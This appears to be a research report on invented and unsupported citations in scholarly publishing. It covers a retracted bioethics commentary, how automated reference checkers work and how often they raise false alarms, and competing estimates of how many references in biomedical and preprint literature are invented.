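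Nearly all of these citations predate chatbots. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) offers early evidence on sources chosen by AI systems. It tested AI agents on open biomedical questions, and almost all the works they cited existed. But of those real works, one language model used as a judge classified 15.9% as not supporting the claim at all, and a second classified 10.6% that way. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the full text. The figures are too rough to show whether the agents were worse than human authors, but they do show that most of the checking remains after someone confirms that a work exists.

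### Why unsupported citations are hard to catch

A checker can discover that a reference is invented without knowing anything about the subject. It is harder to detect a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, because the DOI works and the title and authors are right. The checker needs the full text and enough knowledge to judge whether the author has summarised it fairly. Authors make this harder when they put five references at the end of a paragraph, because the reader can't tell which source goes with which claim. Baethge and Jergas recommend placing each reference directly after its claim.

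The journal's reputation is little help, since its impact factor explained only about 7.5% of the variation in error rates. Judgments of whether a source supports a claim are fairly consistent. In seven of the medical studies, pairs of raters reached an average agreement of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) suggests asking the questions in this order. Can the reader trace the work? Is it valid evidence, or has it been retracted or superseded? Does it contain what the citing author attributes to it? Does the finding apply to the people or setting the citing author is writing about? Does the citing author describe the strength of the evidence correctly, without, for example, presenting a correlation as a cause? The paper classifies each bad citation by the first question it fails. The later questions need more judgement, and people can reasonably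 disagree about whether an author has overstretched a finding.

### The *Journal of Medical Ethics* dispute

One recent case involved both invented references and a real source that did not support the claim it was cited for. In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a commentary by Alexis Demas opposing the Enhanced Games, a proposed sporting event that allows performance-enhancing drugs. In March 2026 *Bioethics* published a reply, *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* (Arandjelović, 2026), which attacked both the commentary's argument and its references.

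Demas had written that the long-term medical risks of these drugs are "well documented", with six citations. Arandjelović concluded that four of the six were invented. For each of the four, Arandjelović searched Google Scholar for the exact title and for similar ones, tried Google, PubMed and Crossref, and searched the journal's website. The only result on Google was Demas's own commentary. Arandjelović also looked up the stated volume and pages and found something else there each time. Arandjelović's bibliography ends with six articles on subjects such as childbirth and spinal arthritis, which are presumably what the journals printed in those places.

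The other two sources existed. One was more than 40 years old, so it was a real citation but weak evidence about what is known now. The other reported that research had firmly established only one physical complication of anabolic steroids, unfavourable changes in blood lipids, and that attempts to find out whether steroids trigger violence had failed, mainly because too many people declined to take part. That is nearly the opposite of "well documented", and no database search would have revealed it.

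Arandjelović agrees that unsupervised use of these drugs can be dangerous, and on this point disputes Demas's evidence more than the claim itself. Arandjelović also says that the errors do not prove intent.

*Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* (Gibson, 2026) quotes an editorial by Udo Schuklenk, the editor of *Bioethics*. Schuklenk wrote that the automated reference check at Wiley, the journal's publisher, would have stopped the manuscript before peer review. Such a check could plausibly have caught the four invented references, but it would probably have passed the reference to the steroid paper, which is real.

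The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted the commentary in July 2026. In the notice, which Information for Practice's *Retraction* (2026) reproduces, the journal says that the references supporting the commentary's arguments do not exist and came from undeclared AI use with inadequate oversight, which it considers a form of misrepresentation. Demas did not adequately verify the references, and told the journal that generative AI had helped with understanding the sources but had not written the text. Help with understanding sources doesn't explain references to works that don't exist, so the AI presumably supplied some of the references too.

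Retraction Watch (2026) reported that the journal had already retracted another paper in May for non-existent references. That author had used AI to "identify and understand" sources, which is a more complete account of how such references get into papers. In the Demas case, the journal's stated reasons do not mention the real source that failed to support the claim. The journal probably would not have retracted the commentary if all six references had existed.

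### Software that checks support

A program can check whether a work exists by comparing a few fields with a database. Checking whether the work supports the claim it is cited for is much harder. Many existing detectors look for similar wording or for unusual patterns in who cites whom. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods miss much of the relationship between a citation and its source. For instance, a sentence that reverses a finding may share almost every word with it. The paper's system has a language model reason about the text and the surrounding citations, then trains a less compute-intensive model to imitate it.

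BibAgent, the program that Li and colleagues built, works more like a human checker. It picks out the paragraphs of the source that most resemble the citing sentence and narrows them down to short passages. A small language model then estimates whether each passage implies or contradicts the sentence. If the model's confidence is at least 90%, the program stops. Otherwise, it passes the case to a larger model.

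When the source is behind a paywall, BibAgent collects what other papers say about it and takes a vote, giving more weight to influential papers. It abstains if it finds too little evidence. This is ingenious but risky, because the other papers may all be repeating a claim with no data behind it, like the irrigation figures that Puy and colleagues traced.

Li and colleagues report that BibAgent was more accurate than general-purpose language models that had the full text, and needed much less computing. They tested it on 6,350 false citations, 25 for each of 254 recent papers. They used a language model to write the errors, and a second model and human experts to check them. Real authors make mistakes by misremembering, skimming or copying, so BibAgent's accuracy on an ordinary paper could be quite different.

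*GANDR* (2026) compares a similar tool with human judgement, using claims from AI-written legal answers. Two people labelled 148 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. The tool caught 87.5% of the claims that people questioned, and about 80% of the claims it flagged were among them. These figures imply that the tool approved roughly 35 claims, about 11 of which people questioned. The tool was also poor at identifying what was wrong. Its choice among four verdicts (supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited) matched the human one only 45.8% of the time, so a person still has to open the source and read it.

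## Checking references automatically

Several free programs can now check in minutes whether the works in a paper's reference list exist. Most follow much the same steps, and each step can make a genuine reference look false or let a false one through.

### How a checker works

The program starts by finding the reference list and splitting it into entries. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but usually not where one reference ends and the next begins. The program may split an entry that runs across a column or page break into two fragments that match nothing, and it may miss other entries. Giving it the authors' source files avoids most of these errors. In tests described in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, a free checker called Hallucinator wrongly flagged 17% of genuine references when it read them from PDFs and 3% when it read BibTeX entries.

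Next the program sorts each entry into authors, title, venue, year and identifiers. If part of an author's name ends up in the title, a genuine reference no longer matches its record. In the same tests, a parser that used fixed rules got the author field right in 85.6% of entries. At that rate, a paper with 40 references would have about six garbled author lists. Having a language model reread the text raised the figure to 98.2%, but models can also add errors. Russinovich warns in *RefChecker*, the documentation for another free checker, that GPT-4o may make up DOIs at this stage.

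The program then looks for the work in databases. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can first check arXiv, a large preprint server, for references that seem to come from there, and then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A search may find no record of a work that does exist. Databases also limit how many requests they accept, and a badly written program may count an unanswered request as proof that the work doesn't exist.

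*sciwrite-lint* (2026) presents a program that checks manuscripts for several kinds of error. In a trial on 30 papers, the program processed 27 and flagged 1,755 problems, or 65 per paper. The check for whether each reference exists produced 1,334 of these, mostly in PDFs whose references had no DOI. For those references, the program used a simple title search, which its developers have since replaced.

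Printed titles and database titles often differ slightly, so checkers score how similar they are instead of demanding an exact match. Khajavi and colleagues use a measure based on the number of single-character changes that would turn one title into the other. In its usual form it is

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

"Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" is one of the papers that Denny and colleagues found listed with the wrong authors. Its full title is 111 characters long, including a subtitle that ends in "AI Code Generation". A genuine reference that leaves out the subtitle scores only 0.42, while a made-up title that replaces "Code" with "Text" scores 0.96. Comparing the main title and subtitle separately, as Denny and colleagues did, lets the genuine reference pass but doesn't catch the made-up one.

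Comparing author names can expose a fabricated reference, but a real author's name can vary between sources. RefChecker's sample output reports an error because a reference has "Minh-Thang Luong" where the database has "Thang Luong". When a reference has three or more authors, RefChecker treats the author list as a sign of fabrication only if fewer than 60% of the names match, so a reference with two false names among five passes.

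The program also needs cut-offs for judging matches. In CiteCheck, a language model compares the reference with the closest record and scores the match from 0 to 10, and two cut-offs divide the scores into exact matches, minor errors and major errors. If the cut-offs are too strict, the program raises false alarms, and if they are too lenient, it accepts invented references. Khajavi and colleagues, whose company FirstPrinciples developed CiteCheck, tuned the cut-offs on part of a set of 982 physics references and correctly labelled 88.9% of another part. The same cut-offs may do worse on other references, because 85% of those in the set led to arXiv and a single language model had written all the errors.

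References that the databases can't settle go to a web search. RefChecker has a language model look for a page devoted to the work, ignoring pages that merely cite it, and then compares the title, authors and year on that page with those in the reference. This can confirm a report or workshop paper that the databases lack. But the model may overlook the right page, or not search at all. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *CiteAudit* that commercial chatbots did not reliably search even when told to.

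References to web pages need a different check. Rao and colleagues released their test for dead and invented links as a short free program, urlhealth. It gives the label "unknown" to links it can't classify. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or led to sites that were only blocking automated visitors.

A person should then search for the remaining references by hand. This step reduced Denny and colleagues' 464 candidates to 30. But someone who has just dismissed 20 false alarms may dismiss the next flag without looking properly. Denny and colleagues recommend that tools explain each flag, so that the person knows what to look for.

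### How the tools compare

Definitions of a bad reference vary between tools. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker to audit four leading computing conferences and counted only non-existent works and large author mismatches, ignoring differences in year or venue. Shi and colleagues' program, CiteAudit, labels a reference fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year does not match the record, with some allowance for name formats and preprints.

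CiteAudit's "fake" label therefore covers many distorted references. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, re-examined the fake references in CiteAudit's real-world test set and kept 423. They traced 252 of these (60%) to one real work, and in 185 cases only the author names were wrong. CiteTracer, the program presented in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, has a middle category, "potential", for cases such as nicknames, blog posts and page numbers that no database records.

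In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (July 2026), Badalova and Mayr compared five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, including wrong venues and DOIs. The tools were Hallucinator, RefChecker, HalRef, CheckIfExist and HalluCiteChecker. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a web tool that checks references against three large databases, and *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes a toolkit that can highlight suspicious entries in the PDF.

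The table combines their results with larger tests of other tools. "Bad" means whatever the testers counted as bad, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Tool | Who tested it | Bad references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Outside researchers | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | Outside researchers | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | Outside researchers | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
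| HalRef | Outside researchers | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | Outside researchers | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |
| GPTZero | Makers of CiteAudit | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| GPTZero | Makers of CiteTracer | 757 of 1,122 (67%) | 372 of 1,001 (37%) |
| CiteAudit | Its makers | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) |
| CiteAudit, with another model | Makers of CiteAnchor | 361 of 467 (77%) | 120 of 2,889 (4%) |
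| CiteAnchor | Its makers | 378 of 467 (81%) | 54 of 2,889 (2%) |
| CiteTracer, from PDFs | Its makers | 1,130 of 1,132 (99.8%) | 69 of 1,015 (7%) |

HalRef did no better than chance, since 31% of the references it flagged were bad, compared with 32% of all the references. This may be because its developer designed it for papers in the format of one family of computational linguistics conferences. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms of the five but missed nearly half the problems. Its own paper reports that the tool found the known bad references in a set of conference papers, but gives no comparable figure for false alarms.

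RefChecker's 36 false alarms may partly reflect how Badalova and Mayr counted. The program reports ordinary errors separately from likely fabrications. Its sample output for a famous 2017 AI paper lists 55 errors in 68 references, including a DOI that is wrong by one digit. Counting all such errors as signs of fabrication would produce many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr's test was also small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document.

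Definitions matter even more for Hallucinator, which mainly compares titles and authors. It caught 88% of the bad references in Badalova and Mayr's test but only 24% of those in BibTeX form in *Source or It Didn't Happen*. Only 398 of the 1,156 bad references in the second test had a wrong title or wrong authors, so most of the 873 that Hallucinator missed had only errors it doesn't check for. But at least 115 of them did have a wrong title or wrong authors.

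GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-written text. Its reference checker accepts only PDFs and requires a paid subscription. In both tests in the table, the checker flagged a large share of genuine references, but both tests come from groups with a competing tool and may not show it at its best. GPTZero's own report on papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, lists fabricated references that the company says it verified, including one credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith". This list shows that the tool can find fabricated references, but not how many of its other flags were wrong.

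The same gap affects tests that use only bad references, because a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports one such test, in which a program using Semantic Scholar alone flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS papers.

Tests with artificial errors can also be too easy. Shi and colleagues built a second test set by altering references taken from clean bibliographic records. They argue that it is realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the bad references in both this set and their real-world set. But GPTZero also flagged 17% of the genuine references in the artificial set and 47% in the real-world set. GPT-5.2, used as a checker without any special software, flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the artificial set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. Messy real bibliographies seem mainly to raise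 the false-alarm rate, so CiteTracer's results, which come from artificial errors in newly typeset bibliographies, are probably better than it would achieve on real ones.

CiteTracer's developers also tested it on 957 references from submissions that conferences had rejected for fabrication. It labeled 97.1% of them hallucinated and the rest "potential". This is evidence that it can catch bad references, but the test again included no genuine ones that it could have wrongly flagged.

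Cost is rarely an obstacle. Russinovich and colleagues scanned a whole conference for about four cents per paper. RefChecker is open source, but its deeper search for fabrications requires an account with a commercial model provider. CiteAudit's code is also public. Tong and colleagues estimate that CiteAnchor saved about $25 in search fees over 3,356 references compared with CiteAudit, or less than a cent per reference.

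Privacy may matter more to a journal, since a commercial model provider would receive unpublished manuscripts. HalluCiteChecker avoids this by using local copies of three databases, but these databases mainly cover computing and nearby fields. CiteAnchor can run an openly available model on the journal's own computers. With that model, it caught 82% of the bad references and flagged 4% of the genuine ones.

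### The survey-paper audit

İlter's audit of surveys of AI research shows that a raw count of flagged citations can far exceed the number of invented references. For the first version, from January 2026, İlter used software to extract 5,514 citations from the PDFs of 50 surveys and could not resolve 939 of them, or 17.0%. İlter classed 78.5% of these "phantoms" as syntax errors and only 5.1%, about 48, as "ghosts", but still took the 17.0% as evidence of a widespread problem with made-up details.

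In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) then went back to the same surveys and found that none of the 939 was a fabricated reference and that even the 48 ghosts were false alarms. İlter explains that the software had often copied the text after a DOI as part of the DOI, so a correct identifier stopped working. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' LaTeX source files and looked up 9,281 references in the DOI system, arXiv, Crossref and OpenAlex. This time, İlter searched again for anything unresolved or only partly matched and judged those cases by hand, instead of treating a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated (0.14%, 95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

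The first audit therefore raised 939 false alarms and missed all 13 fabrications. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the software had extracted nothing. Nine of the 13 also combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of those gave the real work's arXiv identifier. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of these nine, so İlter still had to do most of the work, even with clean input and a better method.

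The two rates, 17.0% and 0.14%, differ by a factor of about 120. Other PDF-based audits may be off by much less, since some of İlter's software errors were unusual. But an unmatched reference is only a possible fabrication, so a count of them is weak evidence of how many references were invented until someone has checked at least a random sample by hand.

### How many flags are right

Even a very accurate tool raises mostly false alarms when invented references are rare. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 references are invented, and that a tool catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It will raise

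- 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 correct flags
- 0.01 × 9,970 = 99.7 false alarms

That makes about 128 flags, of which 22% are correct. The tool would have to flag fewer than 0.29% of genuine references for half of its flags to be correct.

None of the tools in the table came close to that. If each performed as it did in its makers' test, CiteAnchor would raise about 211 flags on these 10,000 references, of which 12% would be right, and CiteAudit would raise about 543, of which 5% would be right. In CiteAudit's own test, 75% of its flags were right, but nearly 14% of the references were bad, compared with 0.3% here. A developer's figure for the share of correct flags is therefore a poor guide for a journal where bad references are much rarer.

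False alarms also add up within a paper. If a paper has 40 genuine references and the tool has a 1% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would reject about a third of such papers, even though they have no fabricated references. At CiteAnchor's measured false-alarm rate, it would reject 53% of them.

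In practice the errors aren't independent. A paper that cites many books, reports or works in other languages will get several false alarms, while one that cites only recent journal articles may get none. This lowers the share of clean papers with a false alarm but puts more of the false alarms on certain authors. *HALLMARK* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reference checkers, reports that false alarms fall unevenly across authors. It advises remeasuring the false-alarm rate before using a tool on non-English or humanities papers, and says a venue should know how the rate differs among its own groups of authors.

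The number of flags on a paper is still informative. Under the same assumptions, fewer than 1% of clean papers would have three or more false alarms. Invented references tend to cluster, and İlter found 11 of the 13 in two papers. It makes sense to check the papers with the most flags first, though an unusual bibliography can also produce many flags. Running a second tool is of limited help because RefChecker, CheckIfExist, Hallucinator and HalRef all search Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. All four tools are likely to flag a work that is missing from those three databases.

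These tools greatly reduce the amount of checking. In the example, a person would look up 128 references instead of 10,000 and still find 28 or 29 of the 30 invented ones. Authors can also run a checker before submission, when a false alarm takes them only a minute or two to resolve and having the source files makes false alarms less common. Editors can use one to decide which papers to examine. Tong and colleagues note that two large AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, passed automated flags to human reviewers in 2026.

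A flag is not enough evidence to reject a paper automatically or accuse its authors of misconduct, and *HALLMARK* advises against both. Someone needs to check the reference by hand first.

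## How common invented references are across science

Automatic checkers flag so many genuine references that counting flags can't show how many references are invented. Researchers can instead confirm each invented reference before counting it, or estimate how much the number of unmatched references has risen since chatbots came into use. The two largest studies, both from May 2026, used different methods. For biomedical papers, one implies about forty times as many invented references as the other.

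### Confirming references or estimating the excess

Confirming each suspected reference, as Denny and colleagues did, produces a list that other people can check. In one part of their study, they took 904 references that named a computing education venue but had no automatic link to a publication. They then searched by hand for the 239 whose titles had no match in Semantic Scholar. A count like this is usually too low, because it misses invented references that the software didn't flag and those that the researchers suspected but couldn't prove false.

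The other approach starts from the baseline rate, the share of references that a checker failed to match before language models were in wide use. Ordinary errors and database gaps should still leave about that share unmatched, so anything above it is probably invention. In its simplest form the estimate is

invented references = *R* × (*u* − *u*₀)

where *R* is the number of references in a given month, *u* is the share of them that the checker can't match, and *u*₀ is the baseline rate. Suppose that the papers posted on a preprint server in one month contain 100,000 references and that 0.7% match nothing, compared with 0.3% before 2023. Ordinary failures explain 300 of the 700 unmatched references, so about 400 are invented. Nobody knows which 400. Each unmatched reference has a 57% chance of being invented, which is no use to an editor deciding about one paper.

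The subtraction works only if ordinary failures continue at the old rate. That rate might change if authors started citing more foreign-language journals, or if the databases did not yet include the newest papers. The baseline also includes any references people invented before 2023, so the method estimates the rise in invented references, which is a little less than the total.

### An estimate from 111 million references

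Zhao and colleagues applied this method to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated between January 2020 and August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for the life sciences, and SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences and law) and from PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of biomedical articles. Zhao and colleagues took a random 10% of PubMed Central's recent papers and left out preprints, to see whether peer-reviewed journals had the same problem.

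The study counted only references whose titles do not exist, so a reference with a real title but false authors passed. The first search, in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Repairing badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54%, and Google Scholar resolved some of the rest.

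Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose lenient matching rules because they preferred to underestimate the problem. Their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* counts two titles as a match if they differ by no more than three characters, or if the longer one begins or ends with the shorter one, which must have at least ten letters or digits. An invented title ending in "machine learning" could therefore match a real book called *Machine Learning*, if the search returned it. A title that Google Scholar listed only because it appeared in other papers' references counted as real if at least three papers cited it, so the phantom article by "Van der Geer" would have passed easily.

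They also compared references that name the same journal or conference, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals would not be mistaken for invention. They measured each month against November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the PubMed Central sample, some unmatched references were to real articles in non-English journals, so they dropped every venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023.

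The unmatched rate stayed fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four collections, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

| Collection | Share of references invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the monthly numbers, extended it to December, and estimated 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The PubMed Central figure must be scaled up from the 10% sample, which contained fewer than 300,000 references a month, so an error in the sample would greatly affect the 2025 estimate.

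A manual check supports the method. Eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. For each collection, the share they judged non-existent agreed with the estimate within the margin of error. That margin is about ten percentage points either way for 100 references, so the check rules out a large error but not a moderate one.

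İlter's hand-checked rate for surveys of AI research is 0.14%, well below the 0.39% for arXiv. However, the surveys go back to September 2024, when the arXiv rate was lower. İlter's rate could also easily have come out higher or lower, because 11 of the 13 fabricated references İlter found were in two papers.

### Many papers with a few, or a few papers with many

Zhao and colleagues argue that the rise is spread across many papers rather than caused by a small number of very bad ones. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.018 points. On arXiv, the increases were 3.6 and 0.10 points.

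The claim is weaker for SSRN, where the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points. A paper with half its references unmatched adds far more to the total than a paper with one unmatched reference. If the worst SSRN papers had reference lists of average length, they would account for more than half of the invented references there. The same rough calculation for PubMed Central gives 3% to 7%.

Rates were also higher in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields.

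### Who cites non-existent works, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues paired each paper that had an unmatched reference with one from the same month and field that had none, and compared their last authors, who in many sciences are the senior ones. Those on papers with unmatched references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts on arXiv, 62.6% fewer on bioRxiv, 73.2% fewer on SSRN and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large teams.

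By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models let inexperienced or careless researchers produce papers much faster. The gap would have narrowed somewhat anyway, because people who started publishing after 2022 have few earlier papers by definition.

When invented references name real researchers, they tend to name prominent ones. On arXiv, names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than names in comparable real ones to match a researcher in the field, but those that did match belonged to people with on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations. The names were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be male. The genuine references in the same papers favoured prominent researchers too. This fits Naser's finding that models mostly suggest widely cited works.

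### What moderation and peer review let through

Moderators at arXiv decide whether a submission is suitable for the site and do not review its references, although their software can flag an unusual bibliography. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, which they estimated was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts many more manuscripts than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the invented references were in manuscripts it accepted.

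Journals did little better with the papers they published. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in those versions. The sample leaves out papers that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure how many invented references journals kept out by rejecting papers. That number may be large. Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work.

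Except at the extremes, a journal's citation impact is a poor guide to its rate of invented references. The top tenth of biomedical journals by citation impact had noticeably lower rates, and the bottom tenth had higher ones. Among the rest, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

### The *Lancet* audit

The other large study began after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary by Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University. Topaz had used the chatbot to polish the text and then checked all the references, but the journal's editor questioned one, which turned out not to exist. He tells the story in an interview, 林's *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026).

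Topaz and four colleagues published their audit, *Fabricated citations* (2026), as a letter in *The Lancet*. It covers 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the method in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Software compared each reference that carried a PubMed identifier with the PubMed record the identifier belonged to. Filters removed harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles, and the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the works cited in the remaining mismatches. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if none of these had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed and only the identifier was wrong.

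This process found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. About one in 2,828 papers published in 2023 had at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, up to 18 February. HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reports that the number of invented references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. There seems to be no comparable audit of papers published since then.

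Most affected papers (91%) had only one or two invented references. The worst example was a 2025 paper on a urological operation, in which 18 of the 30 references the team could check did not exist. All 18 suited the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists.

Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz gives several possible reasons, including that reviews have longer reference lists and summarise more literature, a task people often use AI for. Longer reference lists alone could explain much of the gap, since these rates are per paper and not per reference.

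The audit's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references were probably not invented. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all invented references that the software caught. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods, although the team had validated them on 500 records. Hosseini called the analysis "simplistic" because it treats a passing mention the same as a reference that the paper's conclusions depend on. That is a fair criticism of what the count means for medicine, but it does not affect the count.

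### The *Nature* analysis

Naddaf and Quill report a smaller study that covers more subjects. *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers per month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Grounded AI's tool gave each publication a risk score based on how many of its references had major problems and how closely those problems resembled the ones language models produce. The company had two models write 20,000 artificial papers to learn what such problems look like.

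Reporters then checked the 100 highest-scoring publications by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the flagged references were genuine. The remaining 13 were unclear, often because they cited regional journals in other languages.

About 1.6% of the publications (65 of 4,000) had an invented reference. If the same rate held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would have one. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 90,000 to 145,000, and the five large publishers sampled may not be typical of the rest. The count of 65 is probably too low even for those five, because the tool rated a few hundred more publications as having some risk and nobody checked them.

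### Why the biomedical figures differ so much

Zhao et al. and the *Lancet* team both studied PubMed Central and counted only references to works that do not exist. Comparing their results requires a common unit, such as invented references per 10,000 papers.

- In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 458 had an invented reference in 2025. Affected papers had 1.44 each on average over the whole audit. That makes about 31 per 10,000 papers.
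- In Zhao and colleagues' sample, papers had about 51 references each. At the August 2025 rate of 0.27%, that makes about 1,390 per 10,000 papers.

The second figure is 44 times the first, but it is slightly too high because the 0.27% does not apply to references without titles or to non-academic sources. Dividing the estimated 8,140 invented references a month by the average monthly number of papers in the *Lancet* audit avoids this problem and gives about 1,240, which is 39 times the first figure. Part of the gap comes from comparing August with a whole year in which the rate was climbing. But even against the *Lancet* figure for the last quarter of 2025, the ratio is at least 24.

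The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* team could check only references with a PubMed identifier, which were 97.1 million out of 125.6 million. Each identifier belongs to a real record, so an invented work should not have one. NCBI (2013), a handbook from the US centre that runs PubMed Central, explains that the centre's software searched papers for mentions of other articles and confirmed that each one existed in the target database. The software may have changed since then, but if it works as intended, invented references get no identifier and the audit leaves them out.

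A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article made a similar argument. Few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers, the reader wrote, so publishers or PubMed Central probably added most of them, and faulty matching attached some to invented references. If so, the *Lancet* audit mainly found the invented references that software had linked to the wrong paper. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is numerically plausible. The audit excluded about 11.5 references per paper, and only about 1% of those would have to be invented for Zhao and colleagues' estimate to be right as well.

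The thresholds matter too. With 97 million references to check, even a tiny false-alarm rate would have produced more false alarms than real cases. Topaz told 林 that avoiding false alarms was the hardest technical problem. The filters that solved it probably also discarded some invented references, but we can't know how many without an estimate of recall.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high, but not by a factor of forty. If it were that far off, the students would have found only two or three invented references in every 100 unmatched ones, and they found far more. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to how many invented references biomedical papers contain. The *Lancet* figure is a minimum, useful mainly for showing the trend into 2026.

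The gap is smaller when we count papers. The *Lancet* audit found an invented reference in 0.22% of papers from 2025, about a seventh of the 1.6% in the *Nature* sample. The audit may miss most of a paper's invented references, but it counts the paper if it finds even one. The *Nature* result is close to the 1.43-percentage-point rise that Zhao and colleagues found in the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that 1% to 2% of papers from 2025 cite a work that does not exist, at least in biomedicine and at the large publishers.

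### Did language models cause the rise?

The timing points to language models, but imperfectly. The unmatched rate was flat for nearly three years before ChatGPT's release and rose afterwards, but the steep increase began only in mid-2024. The *Lancet* team attribute the delay to publication times of 100 to 200 days. Counted from ChatGPT's release, those times would put the increase in the spring of 2023, so they explain the delay only if heavy use began about a year later. They do not explain the same delay in preprints, which appear within days.

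Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the delay reflects newer tools that search the web and collect citations automatically. Such tools invent fewer references than a model without search, so this explanation works only if they led many more authors to take references from AI. A simpler possibility is that authors first used chatbots to polish their sentences and only later used them to write passages with citations. None of the studies can distinguish between these explanations.

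A link with AI-written text is stronger evidence that AI is the source. Zhao and colleagues ran a commercial AI-text detector on about 127,000 arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more AI-written text had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. A different detection method gave a correlation of 0.36 across subfields. These correlations are moderate, and detectors make mistakes. Careless authors might also both use AI more and check their references less, but AI would still be the likely source of the invented references.

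The kinds of errors in references have also changed. Topaz told 林 that older errors, such as wrong page numbers, were mostly in references to real articles. Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the problems in 2025 papers differ from those his team saw before language models spread.

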